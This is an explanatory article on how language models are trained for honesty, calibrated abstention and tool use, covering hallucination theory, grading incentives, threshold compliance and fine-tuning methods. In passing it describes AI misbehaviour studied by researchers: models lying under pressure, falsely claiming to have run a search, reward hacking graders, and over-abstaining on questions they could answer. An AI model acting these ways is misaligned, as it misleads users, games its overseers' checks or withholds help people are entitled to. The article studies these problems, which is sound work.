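# Training language models for honesty, reliability and effective tool use

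## What honesty, reliability and tool use mean, and how models are trained

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer piece by piece, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers trained further to follow instructions, answer questions and operate other software. The basic procedure doesn't ensure that an answer is true, that the model answers the same question the same way twice, or that it correctly describes how it arrived at the answer. Developers therefore train for these properties separately. They also train models to use outside tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, for some of the work.

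In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then one of the strongest open models, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. The model could also have recalled the right date, said that it did not know, looked the date up, or falsely claimed to have looked it up.

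### Truthfulness and honesty

In ordinary talk "truthful" and "honest" mean much the same. For machines the words need separating, because a machine can be wrong without any deceit. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, do this by asking what a statement has to match: the world, or the system's own beliefs. They add a term for beliefs that match the world. For every statement S:

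- *truthful*: if the system states S, then S is true;
- *honest*: if the system states S, then the system believes S;
- *undeluded*: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore also truthful. Evans and colleagues point out that a system that has no beliefs and makes no statements trivially meets all three conditions, so training also has to aim at useful answers.

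Suppose the training text held one biography of Kalai that misprinted his birthday as 15 June, and the model now gives that date however anyone words the question. Its answer is false but honest. Now suppose a user insists that the birthday falls on a particular day in autumn, the model gives in, and the user happens to be right. The model has stated a truth dishonestly, because it still answers 15 June when someone asks neutrally in a new conversation.

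It is not obvious whether developers should aim for truthfulness or honesty. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a public standard, because an evaluator can check a statement against the world without settling what a machine believes. They also worry that if training rewards a falsehood and punishes only dishonesty, a system can earn the reward and avoid the punishment by coming to believe the falsehood. Since nobody knows every truth, they settle for forbidding "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system of its time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

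A model can score higher on true answers just by knowing more. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) therefore measured accuracy and honesty separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. They counted a model as accurate when its belief matched the facts, and as lying when it contradicted its belief under a prompt that gave it a reason to mislead. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), while honesty fell (−0.60). These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not describe current ones, but they do show that a model can learn more facts without becoming more honest.

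Developers' own documents use the words differently. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, calls its model "truthful" when it sincerely asserts only what it believes, which is what Evans and colleagues call honest. It exempts performative assertions, such as a persuasive essay a user requested, because both sides know they don't express the model's views. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) counts withholding important information as "lying by omission" and asks the model to be forthright about its knowledge, confidence, capabilities and actions. A revision of August 2026 added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Honesty in this wider sense means that a model asserts only what it believes and doesn't hide what it knows or did. Being forthright about actions matters once a model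 uses tools.

### What a model's belief could be

All of this depends on the concept of belief, for which philosophers have no agreed theory. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts representationalist accounts, which treat a belief as an internal state, with dispositionalist accounts, which treat it as a pattern of behaviour. Researchers have applied both to language models.

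In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask whether a model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses that mark when it produces text. A probe, a small program that reads the model's internal numbers, can search for such a mark. They propose four tests for whatever the probe finds: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A candidate can pass each test to a greater or lesser degree. Sceptics object that a language model only predicts the next word and so cannot believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans still track the truth in some matters because doing so helps them survive and reproduce.

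The behavioural approach needs only questions and answers. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when under no pressure. They ask a neutral question three times, add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no, and record "no belief" if the replies conflict. Smolin and Wilder (2026) set a harder test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They used 500 cases from each of three fields: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. They gave each model 16 different requests about every case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From some of the replies they estimated the model's degree of belief about each case as a single number, which they used to predict the remaining replies. For highly capable models, the predictions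 ranked those remaining replies correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Inferred beliefs therefore do predict what strong models will do, at least for judgements under uncertainty, but the test did not cover the recall of obscure facts.

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday in three tries, so by Ren and colleagues' standard it had no belief about the date. It therefore did not lie, because it had no belief to contradict. It was also not honest by Evans and colleagues' definition, because it stated something it did not believe. Much of honesty training addresses this problem, in which a model asserts an answer without having a belief about it.

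### Hallucination, abstention and other terms

Kalai and colleagues use *hallucination* for a plausible falsehood that a model states with too much confidence, such as the three birthdays. Some hallucinations contradict the prompt. In ten trials, the same model answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Others contradict the training data or facts about the world. Usage varies so much that *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) requires anyone using the term to specify which sources count as the truth and which takes precedence when two conflict. For example, if a web page misprints Kalai's birthday and a model copies it faithfully, the answer is a hallucination when judged against the real date but not when judged against the page.

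Ignorance does not explain every hallucination. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built questions that models of the time often answered wrongly, adding false claims in support. When the models were shown their mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them and GPT-4 identified 87%. Both systems are now old, but the result blurs the line between hallucination and dishonesty, because the models could recognise that much of what they had asserted was false.

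*Abstention* is declining to answer. *Know Your Limits* (2024) treats it as a spectrum from a flat "I don't know" to an answer with a stated doubt, and includes refusals on grounds of harm. The kind relevant to honesty is abstention from lack of knowledge. Its characteristic failure is *over-abstention*. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) sorts replies into correct, wrong and "I don't know", and measures over-abstention as the share of questions that the model answered correctly before training and declines afterwards.

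*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. A model can be well calibrated without being useful, for example if it guesses that someone's birthday is 15 June and puts its chance of being right at about 1 in 365.

*Consistency* means giving compatible answers when someone rewords or repeats a question, or applies pressure that has no bearing on the facts. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) treats agreement across paraphrases as one property of a system that has beliefs. Consistent answers can still be false, as the misprinted biography shows.

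*Reliability* means that a model succeeds consistently on tasks of a given kind, not just on average, and that when it fails, it fails in ways people can foresee and notice. Longer tasks require more reliability at each step. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten independent steps without error only about 35% of the time.

### How developers train a model

A model works on *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. As Herrmann and Levinstein describe it, the model turns each token of the input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a long chain of calculations, which produces a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The pick usually involves some randomness, so a model asked three times for the same person's birthday can give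 three different dates. The calculations depend on the model's *parameters*, which are billions of adjustable numbers, and training changes them.

In **pretraining**, the first stage, the model receives the beginning of a passage and predicts the next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Repeating this over a large part of the internet teaches the model to write fluently and stores facts in its parameters. If many pages give a person's birthday, the right date becomes the likely continuation of "was born on". If only one page or none gives it, the model spreads probability over many equally plausible dates. The resulting *base model* continues documents but has no settled habit of answering or declining questions.

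**Supervised fine-tuning** applies the same adjustment to a much smaller set of example conversations, with answers written by people or another model. The model quickly learns form and manner from these examples, including how to phrase an admission of ignorance. But whoever writes an example may not know what the model knows. If the example answers "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered, the model learns to withhold what it knows. It also learns to give dates it doesn't know when an example supplies a correct date that it could not have produced itself.

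In **preference optimization**, the model writes two answers to a prompt, a person or another model marks the better one, and training makes that answer more probable relative to the other. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is older and less direct. A second model first learns to predict people's ratings, and the language model is then trained to write answers with high predicted ratings. Both methods teach the model to give answers that raters favour, and a rater who cannot check a birthday may well prefer a specific date to an admission of ignorance.

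**Reinforcement learning** trains a model with scores instead of example answers. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader gives each one a numerical score, called the *reward*, and training makes the highly rewarded attempts more likely. If the answer can be checked, the grader can be a simple program that compares a date with an answer key or runs code against tests. If it can't, developers often use a *judge model*, which is a language model that grades attempts against written criteria. When the scoring rule gives a point for the right date and nothing for any other response, a guess scores at least as well as "I don't know". Graders also have flaws, and a model is *reward hacking* when it earns its reward by exploiting them instead of doing the task.

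### A tool call from start to finish

A language model can only produce tokens, so it cannot open a web page itself. A *tool call* works around this limit through a convention that the model and the program running it both follow. For the birthday question, it works as follows.

1. The developer's program places a description of the tool in the prompt, ahead of the user's question. It gives a name, say `web_search`, a sentence on what the tool does, and the input that it expects, here a search phrase.
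2. The model reads the description and the question together. Instead of a date it writes a short piece of structured text that names `web_search` and supplies the phrase "Adam Tauman Kalai birthday".
3. The program recognises the call, stops the model and sends the phrase to a search engine. The model plays no part in the search itself.
4. The program adds the result to the model's input as ordinary text, perhaps a few hundred words from several pages.
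5. The model resumes with the longer input. It writes an answer for the user, or makes another call if the pages did not settle the matter.

The result takes up room in the *context window*, the limited number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. The model still predicts the final answer, so it can misread a page that states the date plainly. Because the call is text, every training method above can teach it. A developer can write example calls, compare good calls with bad ones, or reward calls that lead to the right answer. Researchers call storing a fact in the model's parameters *in-weight learning* and learning to look it up *in-tool learning*.

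### Five answers to one question

| What the model does | Is the answer true? | Is the model honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls the right date | Yes | Yes, if it gives that date steadily |
| Guesses a date | Almost certainly not | No, it asserts what it does not believe |
| Says that it does not know | It makes no claim about the date | Yes, unless it does know |
| Searches and reports a date | As true as the page it found | Yes, if it reports the page correctly |
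| Gives a date and falsely says that it searched | Possibly, by luck | No, whatever the date |

Training that affects one row affects the others. Without a search tool, a model that cannot recall the date can only guess or decline, and training against guesses leaves many questions unanswered. With a search tool, the model can answer some of those questions. But to search sensibly or abstain honestly, it has to distinguish a date it can recall from one that merely sounds right. A model that does this badly will search for everything, which uses extra time and context, or trust its memory when it should not, and users cannot rely on a model that does it well only some of the time.

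The tool also lets the model be dishonest in a new way, by claiming a search it never ran. "I looked it up" makes a date sound more authoritative than a guess, and a user who sees only the final message cannot tell whether the model searched. If the user asks, the model gives a *self-report*, its own account of its conduct, which may also be false. A grader that checks only the date gives a lucky guess passed off as a search the same reward as a real search. The grader needs the log of tool calls to tell them apart.

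## Why standard training and grading reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace guesses like DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays to two stages of development. In pretraining, a model that imitates its training text well will produce specific dates even when the text never gave the right one. Later training and testing mostly use scores that reward a lucky guess and give nothing for "I don't know". The claim about pretraining is a theorem that depends on its assumptions, while researchers can test the claim about scoring by changing the incentives and seeing whether models respond.

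### From writing answers to judging them

Writing only valid answers is in a sense harder than recognising them, because a writer has to avoid every invalid one. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by using a language model as a classifier. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid answers from the training text and half are random errors. For each item, a program looks up the probability that the model assigns to it, and accepts the item as valid if that probability is above a cut-off of 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The classifier's mistakes then set a minimum for the model's own errors:

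error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The *error rate* is the probability that the model writes an erroneous answer.
- The *misclassification rate* is the share of test items that the cut-off puts on the wrong side.
- *|V|* and *|E|* are the numbers of valid and erroneous answers, counting only plausible ones.
- *δ* (delta) is a measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to answers above the cut-off with the total that the training text gives to the same answers.

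The classifier can accept an error or reject a valid answer. If it accepts an error, the model produces that error with probability above 1/|E|. The same error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. If the classifier rejects a valid answer, the model has given little probability to something in the training text. When δ is small, the model puts about as much total probability on answers below the cut-off as the training text does. Valid answers below the cut-off get at most 1/|E| each, so together they take up at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and the rest goes to errors.

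Suppose a model knows nothing about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 possible errors, so the cut-off is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off, so the classifier rejects them all. It misclassifies only the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. Since no date lies above the cut-off, δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often a random date is wrong.

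Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave its high-probability answers too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a single factor would make the training text more probable, so training would keep adjusting them. Kalai and colleagues also cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

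### Facts that appear only once

For facts like birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could learn, the bound depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If that share is 20% for birthdays, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

The birthdays the model saw only once matter because they indicate how much the text left out, even if the model has memorised every one of them. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to meet more new ones. A standard statistical estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next observation is new at the share of past observations that were of something seen exactly once. For birthdays, a new observation is a person whose date the model never saw and can only guess.

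The full theorem subtracts corrections, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for a sample of N training examples. With a million examples, this term is about 12 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed minimum from 20% to about 8%. With a billion, it is half a point, and the minimum is about 19%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get close to this minimum by memorising every answer in the text and guessing at random for the rest.

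Some errors come from representing a task badly rather than from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which models of this kind receive as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. The bound covers these errors too, because a model that represents a task badly also misclassifies answers to it.

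### Which assumptions carry the bound

The proof assumes that the training text has no errors, which makes the result conservative, since a model trained on real text can also copy errors in that text. The result also depends on errors outnumbering valid answers by a wide margin. On a true/false question, |V|/|E| is 1 and the formula gives no guarantee, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice.

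The 20% figure needs a stronger assumption, that each correct answer is random and independent of the others. Birthdays come close to this, but a name or birthplace gives a good clue to a person's native language, so a model could do better on that question than the count of single appearances suggests.

*Innovation* (2026) examines the same issue in an earlier version of the theorem, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. The error term in that version grows with the size of the training text, so with enough text the bound no longer rules out a hallucination rate of zero. This leaves open the hope that collecting more text could prevent hallucination. Kalai and Vempala removed this dependence on size by assuming, roughly, that no unseen claim is much more likely than the others. *Innovation* also distinguishes the conclusion that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the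 conclusion that it does so about as often as facts missing from its training text come up.

The bound depends mostly on calibration, so hallucination is not inevitable. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. It puts all its probability on a reply that is rare in the training text, so its δ is close to 1 and the bound drops to about zero or below. For the same reason, the bound doesn't rule out an error-free system that answers from a database of questions and answers, uses a calculator, and declines everything else. The theorem therefore constrains models that imitate their training text, and later training can move a model away from imitation. Kalai and colleagues see no reason in principle why later training couldn't eliminate hallucinations.

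A model that abstains can still state its confidence accurately, because δ concerns the probabilities the model assigns to pieces of text, not the certainty it reports to the user. The model also doesn't need to know much to do this. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a small model that knows no Māori can simply say so, whereas a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be in its answer.

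### How grading rewards a guess

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. A model that always guesses will outscore one with the same knowledge that abstains when it is unsure.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from dozens of fields). Nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the exception, WildBench, a language model rates replies from 1 to 10. Its criteria assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some hallucinations, so admitting ignorance may still score lower than hallucinating. Letting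 models search doesn't remove the incentive, because the grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much an accuracy score can hide:

| Share of questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading.

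The weak point in this half of the argument is that the survey of benchmarks shows how they score abstention, but not how far developers train models to do well on them. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which models it releases. Grading also isn't the only possible cause of hallucination, since fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can make it hallucinate more.

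### A penalty that makes abstaining pay

To remove the incentive, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into p − t, so answering beats abstaining only if p is greater than t. The table gives the expected score of an answer at three levels of confidence.

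| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2. With that penalty, answering would be worthwhile from about 67% confidence.

With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the SimpleQA ranking reverses. Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 and o4-mini −51. A model that declined every question would beat both with a score of 0. However, neither model was told about a penalty.

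Negative marking is an old idea that the American SAT once used. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold, because when the penalty is unstated, a model that often abstains can score higher or lower than one that often guesses, depending on the value the grader chose. If the threshold is stated, a single model can adapt to it and do best at every value. They also want the rule added to the benchmarks developers already use, since one more hallucination test would have little influence alongside the many that reward guessing.

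### Whether models follow a stated threshold

All this assumes that a model will follow the rule in its prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested that assumption on 12 open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models came from four families, with one version of each taken after supervised fine-tuning, one after preference optimization and one at release. The models answered 1,000 short factual questions under an equivalent form of the rule, in which abstaining earns t points, a correct answer 1 and an error 0.

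At t = 0.75 all 12 scored worse than a model that never answers. A low score alone doesn't prove disobedience, because these models knew the answers to only 35 to 61% of the questions. On 500 of the questions Moon therefore varied the threshold and, separately, added a line to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The average abstention rates were:

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
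|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised abstention by about 70 points, while a stricter threshold slightly lowered it. The models abstained just as much when the threshold was 0.5, so an evaluator who saw only the 91% could wrongly conclude that they were obeying the rule.

Individual decisions were inconsistent as well. A model with fixed beliefs should never decline a question at a lenient threshold and then answer it at a stricter one. Without the extra line, the released version of OLMo 3 7B did this on 40% of questions, and the average across models was 13.5%. With the line, decisions were nearly always consistent, as they would be if the models rated almost every answer as less than 50% likely to be right. Such ratings would be far too pessimistic, because when Moon asked the models whether their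 answers were correct and rescaled the replies to match actual accuracy, 46% of the answers passed the 0.5 threshold, and 71% of those were right.

To check whether the problem was that the models couldn't estimate their own chances of being correct, Moon showed each model its earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching exactly at it, the average was 0.037. The scale gives low scores to gradual responses, so even a model that shifted smoothly around the right points could score only 0.22. Two larger models did better on a smaller set of questions, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31. But when they had to decide about their own answers with the extra line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

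Stronger models seem to respond more to the threshold. Moon quotes results from the later journal version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, in which GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more as the threshold rose. They still answered too often, scoring between −0.05 and −0.31 at t = 0.75 and between −1.01 and −1.50 at t = 0.9, when declining every question would have scored 0. Newer models have replaced all four, and Moon's own experiments stop at 32 billion parameters, so neither set of results establishes how the best current models behave.

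Software can enforce the threshold instead, by estimating the probability that each answer is right and withholding any answer whose estimate is below t. This clearly beat the "I abstain" line at t = 0.5. However, calibrating the estimates requires questions that have known answers and resemble the ones users will ask. When the estimates were calibrated on one question set and applied to another, the method did worse at t = 0.75 than declining every question.

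Moon also tried to train the behaviour directly, by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, which was not in the training data, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. After a second attempt with four training thresholds, the model answered less often as the threshold rose, as intended, with rates of 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. In both versions the caution depended on the exact wording of the prompt. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" made the model answer about 93% of questions at 0.75. The same method with two thresholds worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 0.088 at the untrained threshold of 0.75, up from −0.054, though Moon ran that test only once. Developers can also build the penalty into the reward during reinforcement learning, so that the model learns from being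 penalised for its errors rather than from a description of the penalty.

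## Fine-tuning on example answers and preferences

The oldest ways of training a model to be honest change the examples it learns from. In 2023 and 2024, researchers worked mainly on two approaches. Refusal training fine-tunes a model on examples that give answers to the questions it can already answer correctly and "I don't know" for the rest. Factuality preference training has the model write several long answers, then makes those with fewer false claims more likely. Both methods have to account for what the model has already learned, because training it on a true answer it hasn't learned can teach it to guess.

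### How a true answer can teach guessing

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can teach it to make up answers. If an expert looks up Kalai's birthday and writes it into a training example, a model that doesn't know the date can memorise it, which helps with one question. The model can also learn to answer birthday questions with a specific date in a confident tone, which lowers its training error on every similar example. It will then state dates just as confidently for people whose birthdays it never learned. Leo Gao made this argument in 2021, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made it again in 2023.

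Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They first measured which facts the model knew. For each question they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They called a fact "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of facts. A fact was "highly known" if the most likely answer was right for all ten prompts, "maybe known" if it was right for only some of them, and "weakly known" if only sampled answers were ever right.

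They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on facts that were not in the training data. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving out the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. Accuracy fell later, as the model memorised the unknown examples. When all the training facts were unknown, test accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On highly known facts, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

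A simple formula accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. Learning an unknown example therefore lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. The pattern also held for question types absent from training, though the effects were smaller. Learning where a place is has almost no bearing on who founded a company, so Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably picking up a habit of giving answers it had no basis for.

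Later work points to a different cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect on newer open models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In the smallest model, accuracy on highly known facts outside the training data dropped about 15 points from its peak. They then trained models on invented facts about places and people with either realistic names or random codes. Both should teach a habit of guessing, but realistic names caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of facts, while codes caused almost none, even with a million facts. New facts therefore seem to corrupt similar facts the model already holds. For example, after learning that the fictional "Bergadena" is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan.

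This weakens the case that the accuracy loss came from imitation. It doesn't refute Gao and Schulman's argument, which is mainly about facts the model never learned, because both experiments count errors on facts it had once learned. For facts the model never learned, Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions in the same way as the unfamiliar examples in their training data were answered. Training on guesses therefore leads a model to guess when a question is unfamiliar, and replacing those guesses with "I don't know" should lead it to give that answer instead.

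Developers can limit the forgetting by stopping early or leaving out unknown facts. Meta chose the Llama 3 models' instruction examples to match what the models had learned in pretraining, according to Gekhman and colleagues. If the model has to learn new facts, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation, which penalises the model when its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy. This cut the 15-point loss to about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. With 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, it cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. Self-distillation doesn't teach the model to decline questions about things it doesn't know.

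### Relabelling what the model does not know

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, proposed one of the first methods for teaching a model to express doubt about what it doesn't know:

1. The model answers every training question once.
2. A program checks the answers against a key and sorts the questions into "certain" (right) and "uncertain" (wrong).
3. Each training example gives the correct answer from the key, then asks whether the model is sure that it answered from its internal knowledge. The reply is "I am sure" for certain questions and "I am unsure" for uncertain ones.
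4. The model trains on these examples for one pass.

In the main version, the model still answers, and software can withhold the answers that the model marks as unsure. In a variant, the model expresses doubt instead of answering. The main version's training data includes correct answers that the model didn't know. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest this is risky, although a single pass over the data gives the model little time to memorise those answers.

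Checking one answer is also a crude test of knowledge, because a question the model answers correctly by luck is labeled certain. Another variant, R-Tuning-U, samples ten answers per question and labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain. This sorting needs no answer key, but it can label a question as certain when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

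Zhang, Diao and colleagues scored the models by average precision, which is higher when a model's more confident answers are more often right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 after R-Tuning and 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. Most other comparisons also favoured R-Tuning. LLaMA-13B refused 96% of questions with false premises after R-Tuning and 6% after ordinary fine-tuning. None of those questions had a valid answer, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

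Yang and colleagues measured both sides. They sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions from Llama-2-Chat 13B and compared several ways of turning them into training examples:

- *Absolute* treats a question as known if at least one of the ten answers is right. The example is then one of the model's own correct answers, and otherwise an apology for not being able to answer.
- *Confidence* adds a statement of how sure the model is to the known answers, in words or as a percentage, based on how many of the ten were right.
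- *Multisample* keeps all ten answers but replaces each wrong one with the apology. A question that the model got right three times gives three answers and seven refusals.

Because the correct answers come from the model itself, these examples shouldn't teach it new facts. Yang and colleagues compared the model before and after training with three scores:

- *Prudence* is the share of questions that the trained model declines, among those that it answered correctly neither before nor after training.
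- *Over-conservativeness* is over-abstention as a share of the questions that it answered correctly before.
- *Honesty* = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness).

A model that always answers and a model that always declines both get an honesty score of 50%. On new trivia questions the results were:

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 73.7% |
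| Prompt that permits "I don't know" | 33.8% | 12.5% | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence, in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 74.1% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 75.9% | 68.9% |

Multisample has the best honesty score, but the score gives equal weight to two percentages taken from groups of very different sizes. Of every 100 questions, the untrained model answered about 74 correctly and 26 wrongly. After Multisample training, it declined about 12 of those 74 and at most 18 of those 26. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

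The refusals carried over to other questions. The Multisample model declined 86% of questions about scientific papers from 2023, which it could not have seen. But its over-conservativeness rose to 24.4% on another general question set. GPT-4's rating of its helpfulness on tasks such as summarising and creative writing hardly changed, slipping from 8.62 to 8.56 out of 10.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same 8,000 questions but replaced the apologies with answers from the answer key. This model never declined to answer, and it got only 87.7% right on a set of easy questions that it had answered correctly before fine-tuning.

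Gekhman and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they relabelled the unknown facts, which made up half of their training set. With early stopping, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of test questions, and correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%. Relabelling also stopped longer training from reducing accuracy on the questions the model answered.

### Preferring the more factual answer

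A single label doesn't suit a biography, which may contain dozens of claims that the model knows to different degrees. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, therefore compared whole answers. Their models wrote ten short biographies each of 296 people, and six answers to each of several questions about 150 medical conditions. GPT-3.5 split every answer into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951", which they scored in one of two ways:

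- *Against Wikipedia*: a smaller model checks whether the relevant article supports each claim. The answer's score is the share of supported claims. This procedure is called FActScore.
- *By the model's own confidence*: GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, and a base model answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest matching group, and the answer's score is the average over its claims.

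For every two answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher score became the preferred answer, so ten biographies gave up to 45 pairs. The models then trained on the pairs by *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(better)/π₀(better)) − log(π(worse)/π₀(worse))])

Here π is the probability the model now gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. Truth affects the loss only through the choice of which answer is "better", so the model learns any flaw in the scoring.

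The average numbers of correct and incorrect claims per biography, for new people, were:

| Training | Llama-1 7B correct | Llama-1 7B incorrect | Llama-2 7B correct | Llama-2 7B incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13.8 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| Preferences scored against Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 17.1 | 2.0 |
| Preferences scored by confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 11.3 | 2.1 |

Training and testing both used FActScore, so the models might have learned to exploit it. But people who checked the Llama-1 biographies found a similar improvement, with the share of correct claims rising from 58% to 85%.

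Confidence scoring removed errors too, but the biographies lost some correct claims. It needs no reference text, but it rewards claims the model is confident in, so a misprinted birthday that the model has learned gets the highest score. The score also depends on the size of the largest group of matching answers, even if that group contradicts the claim. A biography that calls Yo-Yo Ma a flautist could score well because all 20 of the model's answers are "cello".

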